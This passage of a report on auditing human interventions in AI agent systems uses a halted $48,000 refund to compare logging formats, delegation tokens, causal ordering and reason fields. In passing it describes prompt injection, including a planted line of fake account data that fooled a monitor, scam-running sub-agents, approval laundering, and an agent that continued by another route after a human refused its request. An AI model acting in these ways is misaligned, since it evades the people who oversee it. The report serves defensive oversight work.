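In the refund case, the planner's handover to the payment agent could produce a delegation record if it passed on authority. The supervisor's click would be an interaction record, the change from "held" to "allowed" would be an authorization transition record, and the payment itself would be an action record. This spreads one release over several entries, but an auditor can replay the transitions in order and see what each party was allowed to do at any moment.

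Sharif's format follows a single agent through a session. Its seven entry types are tool calls, tool responses, decisions, delegations, escalations, errors and lifecycle events such as starting and pausing. None is for a human who halts or releases something. The human is recorded in an optional attachment to an entry about the agent, so a log can satisfy the format without mentioning the supervisor. The draft's own example, a £500 transfer in six entries, contains no human. It shows that the agent approved the payment under "payment-policy-v3.2" with a confidence of 0.97, but gives the reasoning only as a hash.

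Ojewale and colleagues designed their log to cover a model's life from training through approval to deployment, so it would need new event types to record individual payments. Its "risk waiver" closely resembles the supervisor's release and records permission to depart from a normal control for a limited time or purpose. The log also records the owner, rationale, scope, conditions and supporting documents for each such decision.

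In TRACE, Chang and Chang want a record to show the reasoning behind a decision, including what someone claimed, what kind of reasoning the claim needed, what evidence supported it, what was tested, what was missing and what verdict followed. They would allow no lasting change to a system's state without such a record. In their example, a model confidently predicts that a flood rescue plan will succeed, but its own measures of reliability contradict the prediction, so the record puts the plan on hold until a drone has checked the situation. In the refund case, the claim would be that the customer had confirmed by phone and the missing evidence would be the call, so the payment would probably have stayed on hold. Chang and Chang say that the flood example is an illustration and that they have not yet tested the whole loop.

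| Proposal | Built to record | Where the supervisor's release would go | Place for the reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Delegation and permissions across companies | Interaction and authorization transition records | None in the sample records |
| Sharif | One agent's session, step by step | Optional attachment to an entry about the agent | Optional free text |
| Sato | Whole sessions, for auditors and regulators | Entry for a human decision, with a summary at the end of the session | Separate store; mandatory for some decisions |
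| Ojewale and colleagues | A model's development and use | Risk waiver | In every decision entry |
| Chang and Chang | The reasoning behind a claim | Record that must exist before the payment leaves | Claim, evidence, tests, gaps and verdict |

Sato's draft is by far the most elaborate. Its session summary has 22 top-level fields, several of which are lists with fields of their own, and readers are expected to know nine companion documents first. It still has the kind of gap the proposition describes. When an operator restores an agent's authority after a revocation, which amounts to releasing a halt on the whole agent, the entry has no field for a second approver or a rationale. The field for who restored the authority shows only whether it was an operator or a regulator. Unless some other entry supplied the names, an auditor could not apply the second-approver rule.

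Companies should also be careful with the drafts' claims about the AI Act. Sharif gives an outdated start date for the logging duty and misdescribes ISO/IEC 24970, the logging standard, as a standard on life-cycle processes. Sato treats Article 12(3), which covers remote biometric identification, as a general duty to trace AI systems and record human oversight.

For a system like the refund company's, Ojewale and colleagues' format is probably the best starting point, because it is small and treats human decisions as separate events. The company could add Kühlewind and Birkholz's permission changes and Sharif's distinction between entries made before and after an action.

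### How long the form should be

A company can't go back and add a field after an incident, and it doesn't know which rules it will want to check in three years' time. This seems to favour a long list of fields, but people fill in long forms badly. A supervisor with a queue of halted refunds and ten compulsory boxes will soon be typing "ok" in all of them. That can be worse than leaving them empty, because the record then passes every check for completeness.

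Software can reduce this conflict by filling in most of the fields. In the sample record, the supervisor has to supply only the rationale and the evidence. The harness can take the rest from the login, the policy system and the payment queue.

Extra fields of that kind take little storage and add little delay. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 entries a day would need between 3.6 and 7.2 gigabytes a year, before compression. Nian and colleagues timed their tool, which intercepts each tool call, checks it against policy and stores a signed entry with the arguments, output, time and decision. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls. The entries identified the component that made the call, but only part of the chain of parties that had passed the task down to it.

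Ojewale and colleagues limit the length of the record by dividing its fields between a core and what they call profiles. The core has eleven fields and an optional signature, and is the same for every event. A profile adds requirements for a particular sector or level of risk. One of their examples requires an approval before any deployment can finish. A profile for refunds could require the authority limit and the second approver whenever somebody releases a halt, and leave them out when an agent looks up an address. The drawback is that an outside auditor will meet a different profile at every company and have to learn what its fields mean.

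The core of an intervention record should include the rationale, even though people have to type it. Sharif makes this field optional, which encourages companies to leave it out, and the rationale is one of the few things that no other system is likely to hold. Sato's draft adds a useful safeguard by counting, in each session's summary, the human decisions that lacked a required reason. An auditor can use the count to see how often people skipped the reason, but not to detect worthless reasons.

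## Identifying the parties and fixing the order of events

Software can fill in the intervener and the time automatically, so those fields are rarely blank, but they can still be wrong. The recorded intervener may be an account that five people share, and the time comes from a clock that may be out of sync with the one used for the next entry. In the refund case, either problem could lead auditors to blame the wrong party.

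### The person behind the account

The sample record gives the intervener as "supervisor-17", which identifies a person only if one person uses that account. If all five people on the refund desk shared the login "refund-supervisor" and left the screen open all day, the record would show only that someone at the desk released the halt, and each of them could deny it. An auditor would have to check the shift rota or the door-entry system, which might narrow the list without identifying who did it.

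The company should give each person their own login and record the role separately, because the authority to release a payment usually comes with the role. It should never reassign an old identifier to a new employee. For large payments, the software can also prompt the supervisor to confirm their identity on release, for example with a security key. The log should show which check took place, since a password typed at 9:00 is weak evidence of who clicked a button at 10:02:14.3. If privacy is a concern, the log can hold staff numbers instead of names, provided the company keeps the list that links the two for as long as it keeps the log.

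### Which agent acted

An agent is harder to identify than a person, because a company can copy it, restart it or update it between two refunds. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt et al., 2024) proposes an identifier for each "instance", roughly one chat session with one user and one history. Instances of the same product can behave differently because they received different instructions or because an attacker hijacked one of them. The proposed identifier has one part for the system and one for the instance, so the refund company's might be "payment-agent-3.1:8842".

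Chan and colleagues also suggest when an identifier should change:

- If the underlying model changes, or someone trains it further, the system part changes.
- If a user reloads a saved session, the instance keeps its identifier, because its earlier history may explain what it does next.
- If a user has an answer regenerated, the new branch becomes a new instance with a link to the old one.
- If one instance creates another, each has its own identifier and a link to the other.

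Links between instances help investigators trace responsibility when agents create more agents. In one hypothetical case, a user sets up an agent to run phone scams, and the agent creates sub-agents to make the calls, perhaps through several AI providers. The phone company stores each sub-agent's identifier with the call, and investigators follow the links back to the first agent and its user. A user can easily evade the links, though, by copying the text of one session into a new one by hand.

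An instance identifier is not enough if the auditor can't find out which software was running. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes between the trained model, the configured agent and the "workload", which is the particular process running on a particular machine. An intervention record also needs the harness version and the operator.

| Identifier | What it picks out | What an auditor could ask in the refund case |
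| --- | --- | --- |
| Instance | One run of the agent, with its own history | Where did this run get the account number? |
| Model version | The exact trained model | Did the planner's mistakes begin with an update? |
| Harness version | The program that called the tools and wrote the log | Could this version lose a halt? |
| Workload | The running process | Which of the copies running at 10:02 sent the payment? |
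| Operator | The organisation running the agent | Who has the remaining logs, and who must answer for them? |

Companies are probably most likely to leave out the harness version. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites research in which coding harnesses running the same model differed by up to 40 times in how much text they processed per solved task. A harness fault also caused the loss of approved work in CrewAI. An auditor who knew only the model version could not tell whether a run came before or after the fix.

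A product name is not enough to identify a model version. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI had released several versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's safety document.

Outsiders have even less information for identifying agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 agents, and seven of them publish stable identification strings and network addresses that a website could check. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically. Anyone can copy an unsigned identifier. Chan and colleagues advise against treating even a good identifier as the sole or conclusive evidence in an investigation.

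### Carrying the delegation chain

The auditor needs the delegation chain to determine on whose behalf the payment agent acted, because the agent's identifier does not show this. The chain lists, in order, the parties through which authority passed, and each system has to pass it on to the next.

One way is to use tokens, small signed pieces of data that a program presents to prove who it is or what it may do. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, build on OpenID Connect, a common standard for logging in to one service with an account from another. Their scheme works as follows:

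1. The user logs in with an identity provider and receives a token that identifies them.
2. The user registers the agent with the same provider, and a second token describes the agent.
3. The user signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets limits and an expiry time.
4. The agent presents the tokens to a service, which checks the signatures, the references and the limits before it acts.

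For example, whoever asked for the refund could authorise the planner to prepare that one refund before noon. The payment service could check the authorisation without trusting the planner.

The scheme mainly covers the step from a person to an agent. For longer chains, *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes token exchange, in which an agent swaps the user's token for a new one that identifies both the user and the agent. Each further agent adds a level. The payment service could then read from a single token that the payment agent was acting, that the planner had passed it the work, and that a particular employee had asked for the refund.

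Listing the parties does not limit what they may do. *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that authority should shrink at each handover, but that token exchange does not itself calculate and enforce the reduction. A planner that may handle any refund could pass all of that authority to an agent that needs to make one payment. According to *AIP* (2026), this is hard to fix because a token in the usual format cannot be altered after it is signed. An agent that wants to give a helper less authority needs a new token, and creating one without the issuing server breaks the cryptographic chain. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) proposes that a sub-agent instead present its own key with a signature from each parent, leading back to a key that the organisation issued. The receiver counts the signatures to learn how many handovers occurred.

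Workload identities are used to check that the program making a request is the one it claims to be. Under the SPIFFE standard, the issuing software inspects a process before giving it a short-lived certificate. It may check which system account the process runs under and which packaged program it came from, so a rogue process on the same machine can't get the payment agent's certificate just by requesting it. But as Otsuka and colleagues stress, the certificate authenticates the process, not the instructions inside it. It remains valid even if someone has given the payment agent a malicious prompt.

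Systems also need to pass along trace context, the labels that connect their log entries. The existing web standard covers these labels but not identity, delegation or permission. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest adding the acting party, the party it acts for and the current state of its authority to each request. They would keep a plain list of the parties in the trace context and the signed chain in the token. An auditor could then compare the two and ask why a planner appeared in only one of them. Nobody has yet written the specification for reconciling the list with the chain.

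### Where the chain breaks

Attribution fails most simply when a sub-agent uses its parent's credentials. Suppose the planner gives its key to the payment agent. The payment service identifies senders by their keys, so it logs the planner as the sender even though the payment agent made the payment. The planner then appears to have both chosen the wrong account and paid it, and the auditor can't examine the payment agent's conduct separately.

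The chain of delegation can also omit the user. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that summarises a task and passes part of it to a sub-agent. When the sub-agent calls a tool, the tool can verify the calling software from its credential, but the credential omits the person who wanted the work done, so the tool can't connect the action to anything the user authorised. A gap can remain at the last step even when the rest of the chain is complete. Otsuka and colleagues found that under MCP, a widely used protocol for connecting agents to tools, a tool call has no verifiable link to the consent or policy check that justified it.

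Weak credentials seem to be common. According to figures quoted by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent parties with their own identity, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. They also found no production-ready standard that lets every service in a chain trace the chain back to the person who started it. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) considered it too early to judge whether identity systems for agents would work at scale.

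A company can still do a good deal within its own systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends credentials that expire and that an agent cannot transfer. If the payment service accepted only the payment agent's own key, the planner couldn't act as that agent. The company can also log every handover and reject any request that lacks a label for the event before it.

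### Why timestamps do not give the order

Even if the record identifies every party correctly, the auditor has to know who acted first. Two computers' clocks rarely agree exactly, and the difference between them is called clock skew. For example, the payment service's clock might be 1.2 seconds behind, while the clock that timed the halt and the release is correct.

| Event | True time | Logged time |
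| --- | --- | --- |
| Checker halts the refund | 10:02:11.4 | 10:02:11.4 |
| Supervisor releases the halt | 10:02:14.3 | 10:02:14.3 |
| Payment leaves | 10:02:15.0 | 10:02:13.8 |

The payment actually left 0.7 seconds after the release. In the log, the gap is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 seconds, so the payment appears to have left half a second before the release.

This changes who looks responsible. The payment agent seems to have ignored the halt and made the payment 2.4 seconds after it began. The supervisor seems to have released a payment that had already gone through, so the doubtful phone call hardly matters. The company might shut down an agent that followed its instructions and leave the supervisor's conduct unexamined.

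If each clock may be off by up to *e* seconds in either direction, two timestamps settle the order of events only if they differ by more than 2*e*. Recording the timestamps to more decimal places would not help, because it does not reduce the clocks' error. To settle the order of events logged 0.7 seconds apart, both clocks would have to be accurate to better than 0.35 seconds, so the one second that EU trading rules allowed for voice trades would be too loose here. Programs can exchange messages within milliseconds, so putting those messages in order would require even more accurate clocks.

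A timestamp can record when the supervisor clicked, when the click reached the server or when the server wrote the log entry. If a busy server writes its entries late, they can appear in the wrong order even when the clocks are synchronized.

### Establishing the order without trusting the clocks

In 1978, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined an order of events that needs no clocks. Event A "happened before" event B in any of these cases:

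- A and B took place in the same process, and A came first.
- A was the sending of a message and B was its receipt.
- A chain of such steps leads from A to B.

If none of these applies in either direction, the events are concurrent, meaning neither could have influenced the other through the system. The supervisor's release happened before the payment because the release message reached the payment service before the service paid. A colleague who approved an unrelated refund at the same moment acted concurrently.

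**Causal references.** The easiest way to record causal order in a log is for each entry to refer to the entry that led to it. In the sample record, the payment service's entry includes `"result_of": "int-0047"`, which refers to the supervisor's release. With the slow clock, the payment is logged at 10:02:13.8 and the release at 10:02:14.3. The payment service could not have received a reference to a release that had not yet happened, so the release came first and the payment service's clock must be at least half a second behind. The true order is halt, release, payment. The payment agent waited for permission, so the auditor goes back to examining the supervisor.

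This works only if the payment service takes the reference from the release message and logs it when it pays. If the harness adds the reference later by looking for the release closest in time, it will repeat the error the clock caused. A label such as "int-0047" is also easy to guess, since the halt was "int-0046". A random label or a hash of the release entry would be better evidence.

Shah and Kathrotia tested how much it helps to record links between each output and its inputs. They planted faults in 120 runs of their own software and traced each failure backwards through the records. They found the step at fault in 98.3% of runs with full records and in 48.3% without those links.

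**Sequence numbers.** Each system can also number its own entries. Suppose the payment service logs these three:

| Number | Event | Payment service's clock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 881 | Halt received | 10:02:10.3 |
| 882 | Release received | 10:02:13.2 |
| 883 | Payment sent | 10:02:13.8 |

The numbers show that the payment followed the release, even if someone reset the clock between the two entries. They do not record the order of events in other systems.

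The auditor can use the same messages to estimate the skew. The release left the harness at 10:02:14.3 by the harness's clock and reached the payment service at 10:02:13.2 by the service's clock. A message can't arrive before it leaves, so the service's clock is at least 1.1 seconds behind. Suppose the service sent its confirmation at 10:02:13.8 by its own clock, and the harness received it at 10:02:15.1 by the harness's clock. Then the service's clock is at most 1.3 seconds behind, and the true skew of 1.2 seconds falls within these bounds.

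**Logical clocks.** When a chain of messages links two events, a counter can replace the clock in ordering them. Under Lamport's scheme, each process adds one to its counter at every event and sends the number with each message. The receiver takes the larger of its own number and the one it received, then adds one. The earlier of two linked events therefore always has the lower number.

The reverse does not hold, so a lower number does not prove that an event came first. A vector clock fixes this by keeping one count for every process. Here are both schemes for the refund, with the payment agent and payment service treated as one process and each message sent as part of the event that prompted it:

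| Event | Lamport's counter | Vector (checker, supervisor's console, payment service) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checker halts the refund | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Payment service receives the halt | 2 | (1, 0, 1) |
| Console receives the halt | 2 | (1, 1, 0) |
| Supervisor releases the halt | 3 | (1, 2, 0) |
| Payment service receives the release | 4 | (1, 2, 2) |
| Payment leaves | 5 | (1, 2, 3) |

One event happened before another if none of its counts is higher than the other's and at least one is lower. The release, (1, 2, 0), therefore happened before the payment, (1, 2, 3). If the payment agent had ignored the halt, its payment would have the vector (1, 0, 2). That vector and the release's each have a count higher than the other's, so the two events would be concurrent and the agent would have paid without permission. Lamport's counter could mislead an auditor here, because the unauthorised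 payment would be numbered 5, like the authorised one, if the payment service had logged two other steps first.

Vector clocks also show what each party could have known. If the payment's vector were (0, 0, 1), the halt would never have reached the payment service, and nobody could fairly accuse the payment agent of ignoring it. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example from software development. One agent tests a change to a program and reports a pass, then finds a failure. Another agent merges the change while the message reporting the failure is still on its way. A log ordered by sending time would show the failure before the merge and make the merging agent look careless, although it acted correctly on what it had received.

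Bollig measured the overhead of a monitor that uses vector clocks. For four agents in this example, it took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event, not counting the time to send the data, and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a separate test, increasing the number of participants from two to 32 raised the added data from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes per message. That overhead is acceptable for refunds, but causal references would be enough for most of them. Neither method covers what people tell one another outside the system, for example by shouting across the office.

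**Trusted timestamps.** An outside timestamping service can show that an entry wasn't invented later. The company sends the service a hash of the entry, and the service signs the hash together with the time and returns them. If the signed time for the supervisor's release is 10:02:16, the entry existed by then. The signature doesn't prove that the supervisor clicked at 10:02:14.3, and if the payment entry has the same signed time, it doesn't show which came first.

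### What existing agent logs leave out

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) used their software to check recorded agent runs from three public collections for risky actions, such as payments and deletions, without an earlier approval. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, they report that these existing logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, a finding that Shah and Kathrotia cite.

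| Collection | Contents | Runs or records | With an explicit approval | With real timestamps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo | Agents facing hidden malicious instructions | 6,899 | 0 | 0 |
| STAC | Chains of harmless-looking steps that end in harm | 483 | 6 | 0 |
| R-Judge | Agent records labelled safe or unsafe | 571 | 2 | 0 |

These collections were made for security research and aren't logs from working companies, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often a real payment system omits the time. They are still useful for seeing how a rule behaves when the record lacks the evidence it needs. Because the AgentDojo runs contained no approvals, the software flagged every risky action it recognised. It caught 70.1% of the successful attacks but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs. In the banking tasks, the share of harmless runs flagged was 79.2%, because the job was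 to make payments.

Better logging software would not have recovered approvals in AgentDojo, because the user gives one instruction at the start and has no later turn in which to approve anything. Kekatos and colleagues also examined τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents must ask customers before changing their bookings or orders. In 1,039 of 1,980 runs, the customer clearly gave permission before the change. But none of the 26 tools in τ-bench recorded an approval, so the permission existed only in the conversation. An auditor would have to decide what the customer's "yes" referred to, whereas a separate approval entry would make that clear.

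The missing timestamps matter even though the runs preserved the order of the steps. Suppose a company may export a customer's data only within 24 hours of consent. An export after 12 hours complies and one after 48 hours doesn't, but the order is the same in both cases. Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to test such rules. An intervention record therefore needs both the time and a causal reference.

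One rule in their study flagged payments to recipients who had not appeared in earlier account data. When they planted a single line that looked like account data, the software accepted the attacker's account in 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. The trick stopped working once the software accepted only data returned by a lookup the agent had actually made. For the same reason, a payment service should accept a reference to a release only from the release message itself, not from text an agent passes on.

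Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every event, including the time, the actor, the session and an approval identifier. In the refund case, the approval identifier would serve as the causal reference. The list has no field for the model version, the harness version or the reason. Shah and Kathrotia also propose counting how often the system has acted on each approval, because an agent that retries or restarts can use the same approval twice. If two payments of $48,000 referred to the supervisor's single release, the auditor would know that the supervisor had approved only one.

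## Capturing the reason at the moment of intervention

Other systems can often confirm who released a halt and when, but rarely why, so a lot depends on the form the supervisor sees before clicking. One form collects the reference number of a phone call, and another collects "confirmed with customer by phone". (Even a good form collects only stated reasons, and people and AI models may not know their real ones.)

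### The reason for a rule and the reason for a decision

An auditor needs to know both why the supervisor released the payment and why the company required a person to deal with halted payments, perhaps because of an earlier fraud. The two reasons lead to different people. If the rule was bad, the person who wrote it may share the blame with the person who applied it.

The Human Escalation Mechanism draft, one author's proposal, keeps the two apart. Sato calls the reason for a rule a Policy Rationale Declaration. An early version of the draft by Sato lists its contents:

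- a class, such as regulatory, contractual or safety
- an explanation in plain language
- a citation, if the rule rests on a regulation or a contract
- a date by which someone should review the rule

The software must refuse to load a rule that sends decisions to a human without such a declaration. If the review date has passed when the rule next sends a decision to a human, the software raises an alert. The company also stores the name of whoever registered the declaration, although the person making the decision doesn't see it. The current draft cuts this description to two sentences, so a developer would have to find the fields in the old version.

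The reason for a single decision goes into a Decision Rationale Record, which has four fields:

| Field | Contents | When the draft requires it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rationale class | One of eight codes, such as "safety assessment", "operational judgment" or "insufficient context" | In every such record |
| Rationale text | An explanation in the person's own words | Whenever the record is compulsory |
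| Safety basis | The safety or risk grounds for the decision | Terminating a session; approving certain medical, aviation and nuclear actions |
| Reference | An incident number, regulation or contract clause | Never |

The draft requires the whole record only for the decisions in the third row, recommends it for an approval with constraints, and leaves it optional for a plain approval. Releasing the refund was a plain approval, so the supervisor could have released it without giving a reason. This is backwards for a company that makes payments, because releasing a refund can lose the money for good, while stopping one usually only delays it.

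The reference is the field an auditor would most want, but it is always optional. The supervisor's digital signature covers the decision and its time but not the reason, so it doesn't prove on its own who wrote the reason.

### Choices in designing the form

Most forms need both a reason code and a free-text field. A code takes one click, and software can count it. The company could use codes to find every release that was based on a phone call, then check a sample against the phone system. Free text is slower to write and harder to search, but only it can record a reason that nobody foresaw.

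A good reason code describes something the person did or saw, such as "Called the customer", which is either true or false. "Operational judgment" would fit almost any decision a supervisor could make, so an auditor learns very little from it.

A halt should take effect at once, with the reason recorded afterwards, because a supervisor who sees money leaving shouldn't have to fill in a form first. The system can require a reason before it releases a payment, since the payment is already on hold. Asking first also prevents people from fitting the reason to the outcome. A supervisor who explains a release the next day, after the customer has complained, may well remember a more careful check than the one they made.

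Sato's draft requires a reason before a session can be terminated. The software has already frozen changes while it waits for the human, which makes the delay less dangerous. A company without such a freeze should accept the termination order first and ask for the reason afterward. A reason that arrives late needs its own entry and timestamp.

Compulsory reason boxes attract entries such as "ok", so the company should require a reason only where a mistake would be serious, and should accept "no check made" as an answer. That answer is more useful to an auditor than an invented check, and the software can send such cases to a second approver.

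**One reason or several.** Suppose the supervisor released the refund because of a call and also because the customer had received earlier refunds at the same account. If the call turns out not to have happened, the auditor will want to know whether the supervisor already had the second reason at the time. Sato's record has room for only one code. But if the form lets people tick any number of boxes, a cautious person will tick them all. A main reason with room for one or two others is probably enough.

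The record should link to the rule and the evidence behind the intervention. Software can fill in the rule, but the supervisor has to supply the evidence and may not have seen enough of it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. For example, the release screen might show $48,000 and an account ending in 7702, but not that the customer's own account ends in 3318. The paper also cites work on "approval laundering", in which the action that runs differs from the one the person approved. The record should therefore include what the screen displayed.

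People who refuse an agent's request should also record why. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' requests, one interviewee refused several requests and saw the agent carry on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the limit they had tried to set. If they had recorded that limit as the reason for refusing, an auditor could at least compare it with what the agent did next.

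### What doctors enter when they override a warning

Hospitals have collected such reasons for more than twenty years. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software may warn of an allergy, a wrong dose or an interaction with another drug. The doctor can override the warning, often by choosing a reason from a menu. This is close to what the supervisor did with the checker's halt.

Doctors override most of these warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

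One of the largest studies, by Karen Nanji and colleagues in 2014, covered 157,483 alerts on about two million drug orders, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*. Doctors overrode roughly half of the alerts. Reviewers examined a subset of the overrides and judged 53% appropriate, but the figure was 92% for allergy warnings and only 12% for warnings about patients' kidneys.

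Nanji later led a study of inpatients at a 793-bed hospital. The Becker's Hospital Review article *73% of medication-related EHR alerts are overridden* reports that clinicians overrode 73.3% of warnings about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. About 60% of all overrides were appropriate, but only 2.2% of overrides of kidney-related warnings were.

A high override rate is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, because the warning was often useless. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, doctors overrode 88.2% of 38,409 warnings about very severe interactions. One combination of two kinds of blood thinner caused almost half of the warnings. If supervisors release nearly every halt of one type, and later checks show they were right, the refund company should fix the checker.

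The number of warnings may matter as well. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, 40 prescribers each triggered more than 20 kidney warnings and overrode 90.5% of them. Prescribers with fewer warnings overrode 70% on average. Reviewers found only 85 of the 289 overrides they checked appropriate. (The busiest prescribers may also have had different patients, so the comparison doesn't prove that the volume of warnings caused the overrides.)

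Reviewers in these studies could reach a verdict because they could compare the stated reason with the patient's chart and published guidelines. Their agreement was high in the studies that measured it. An auditor of the refund company has no chart, so the stated reason has to refer to comparable evidence, such as the phone system's records.

The reasons doctors gave were often promises to do something later. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of drug interaction warnings in primary care. Doctors chose "will monitor as recommended" for 43.9% and "will adjust dose as recommended" for 16.9%. In a Saudi hospital, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found similar reasons for 33.0% and 27.1% of 6,551 overrides. Together, the two reasons accounted for about three-fifths of overrides in each study. To test such a reason,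 an auditor has to find out whether the doctor kept the promise.

The reason "Patient has already tolerated combination" is easier to test, because the chart should show the earlier prescription. It accounted for 15.7% of the overrides in primary care and 25.7% in the Saudi hospital. The refund company should prefer codes like this one, which refer to checks that have already been made.

Many entries contained no medical reason. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two other Saudi hospitals, where staff had a menu of eleven reasons. They chose none of them for 37.7% of overrides. For another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which doesn't identify the physician or explain the approval. These two groups total about 3.4 million overrides.

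Staff at those hospitals typed something in 13,461 cases, and 68% of what they typed was nonsense, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". A compulsory text box would presumably have produced much more nonsense. The menu option "other" was little more informative in the primary care study, where doctors chose it 98 times and explained it 18 times.

### Why drivers took over from self-driving cars

From the mid-2010s, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their "disengagements" every year and describe the causes. A disengagement occurred when the technology failed or when safety required the test driver to take over. Google's first report used categories such as "perception discrepancy", "software discrepancy" and "unwanted maneuver of the vehicle".

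Outsiders could learn little from such phrases. "Perception discrepancy" might mean that the car missed a pedestrian or that it briefly misjudged a parked van. Researchers comparing companies also found that each used its own wording and had some discretion over which takeovers counted. A cautious driver produced worse figures than a bold one, so publishing the totals gave companies a reason to intervene less, or at least to report less. The refund company would create the same incentive if it judged supervisors by how many payments they put on hold.

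The state has since changed its reporting rules. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new requirements on 28 April, some effective immediately and others over the following months. Companies must report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled. The announcement doesn't mention disengagements.

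A sensor can register hard braking without anyone explaining it. For agents, the nearest equivalents are how long the supervisor had the halt on screen and whether they opened the customer's file. The company should log both alongside the stated reason, but they can't replace it, because a record that the file was opened doesn't show what the supervisor concluded from it.

### Defaults, copied text and hasty approvals

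If a form opens with a reason already selected, one click records it, and an auditor can't tell whether the person chose that reason or just left the default in place. People are also somewhat more likely to pick the first reason on a list. To reduce this effect for decisions, Sato's draft requires software to list the options in random or alphabetical order, and the company could do the same for reasons. Alphabetical order with nothing preselected is probably better, because random order would slow down people who use the form all day.

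Copied text is harder to spot. The supervisor's reason, "confirmed with customer by phone", is 32 characters long, and only 2.9 seconds passed between the halt and the release. To type it in that time, the supervisor would have had to type about 130 words a minute without reading anything first. More likely, they pasted it or picked it from a list of recent entries. That doesn't prove dishonesty, because someone who makes the same decision every day may reasonably reuse the same sentence. The form should log whether the person typed, pasted or selected the text, so that an auditor doesn't have to guess.

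The best measurements of hasty approval come from programming agents, which ask permission before they run commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Its earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so these rates alone don't show that people had stopped reading.

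Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these figures in support of making the automated check its default. The testers also weren't working on their own code, which may have made them less careful, but that wouldn't easily explain why they got worse as the session went on. Real users were much more selective about plans than about single commands, and rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. People seem to pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

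Some people avoid approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents' access to files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, people had switched on automatic approval. In 31, including a few of the same reports, the request gave too little information to judge. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

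*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. Some tools also let people approve a whole session at once. The record has to show whether a person approved a single action or a whole session, because their reason for approving the first action may not apply to the fiftieth.

Asking users less often would help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a model reviewed 18 actions in advance. It allowed eight and passed ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the assigned task.

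Sato's draft tries to catch tired approvers while they work. It gives each one a readiness score between 0 and 1, which is a weighted average of five parts:

| Part | Default weight | Scores 0 when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of response | 0.25 | Decisions take less than three seconds |
| Variety of decisions | 0.20 | The last ten are identical |
| Reasons supplied | 0.20 | The person gave none of the recommended reasons |
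| Length of session | 0.20 | The session has passed its maximum length |
| Signs of emotional strain | 0.15 | All three signs are present |

If the score falls below 0.40 and there is another warning sign, such as three approvals in a row in under ten seconds each, the software stops accepting approvals from that person, by default for 30 minutes.

Suppose someone near the start of a session gives ten identical approvals, each in under three seconds and each of a kind for which the draft recommends a reason. Speed and variety score 0, while session length and emotional strain score 1. If the person gives no reasons, the total is 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35, and the software imposes a break. If they type "ok" every time, the total rises to 0.55 and they can carry on. The score counts reasons without assessing them, so people can raise it with entries that an auditor can't use.

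Another rule could cancel the break. To guard against an attacker who deliberately tires people out, the draft has the software check where the requests behind the low score came from. If one agent session produced more than 40% of them in the last 15 minutes, the software raises an alert instead of imposing a break. This could happen routinely at a company with one checker agent.

The draft would also miss a single careless decision, because one release in 2.9 seconds near the start of a session would leave the score well above 0.40, whatever the size of the payment. The company would need a separate rule, such as a minimum reading time for large refunds. Supervisors could still wait out that time without reading, so the form should also require something they can't know without checking.

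### A form for the refund case

The form below would replace the single text box in which the supervisor entered five words.

| Question | Possible answers | What the software checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What did you check? | Call with the customer; message from the customer; bank's confirmation of the account holder; something else; no check made | That the supervisor chose an answer, with nothing preselected |
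| What is its reference? | Number of the call, message or confirmation | That it exists, concerns this customer and came before the release |
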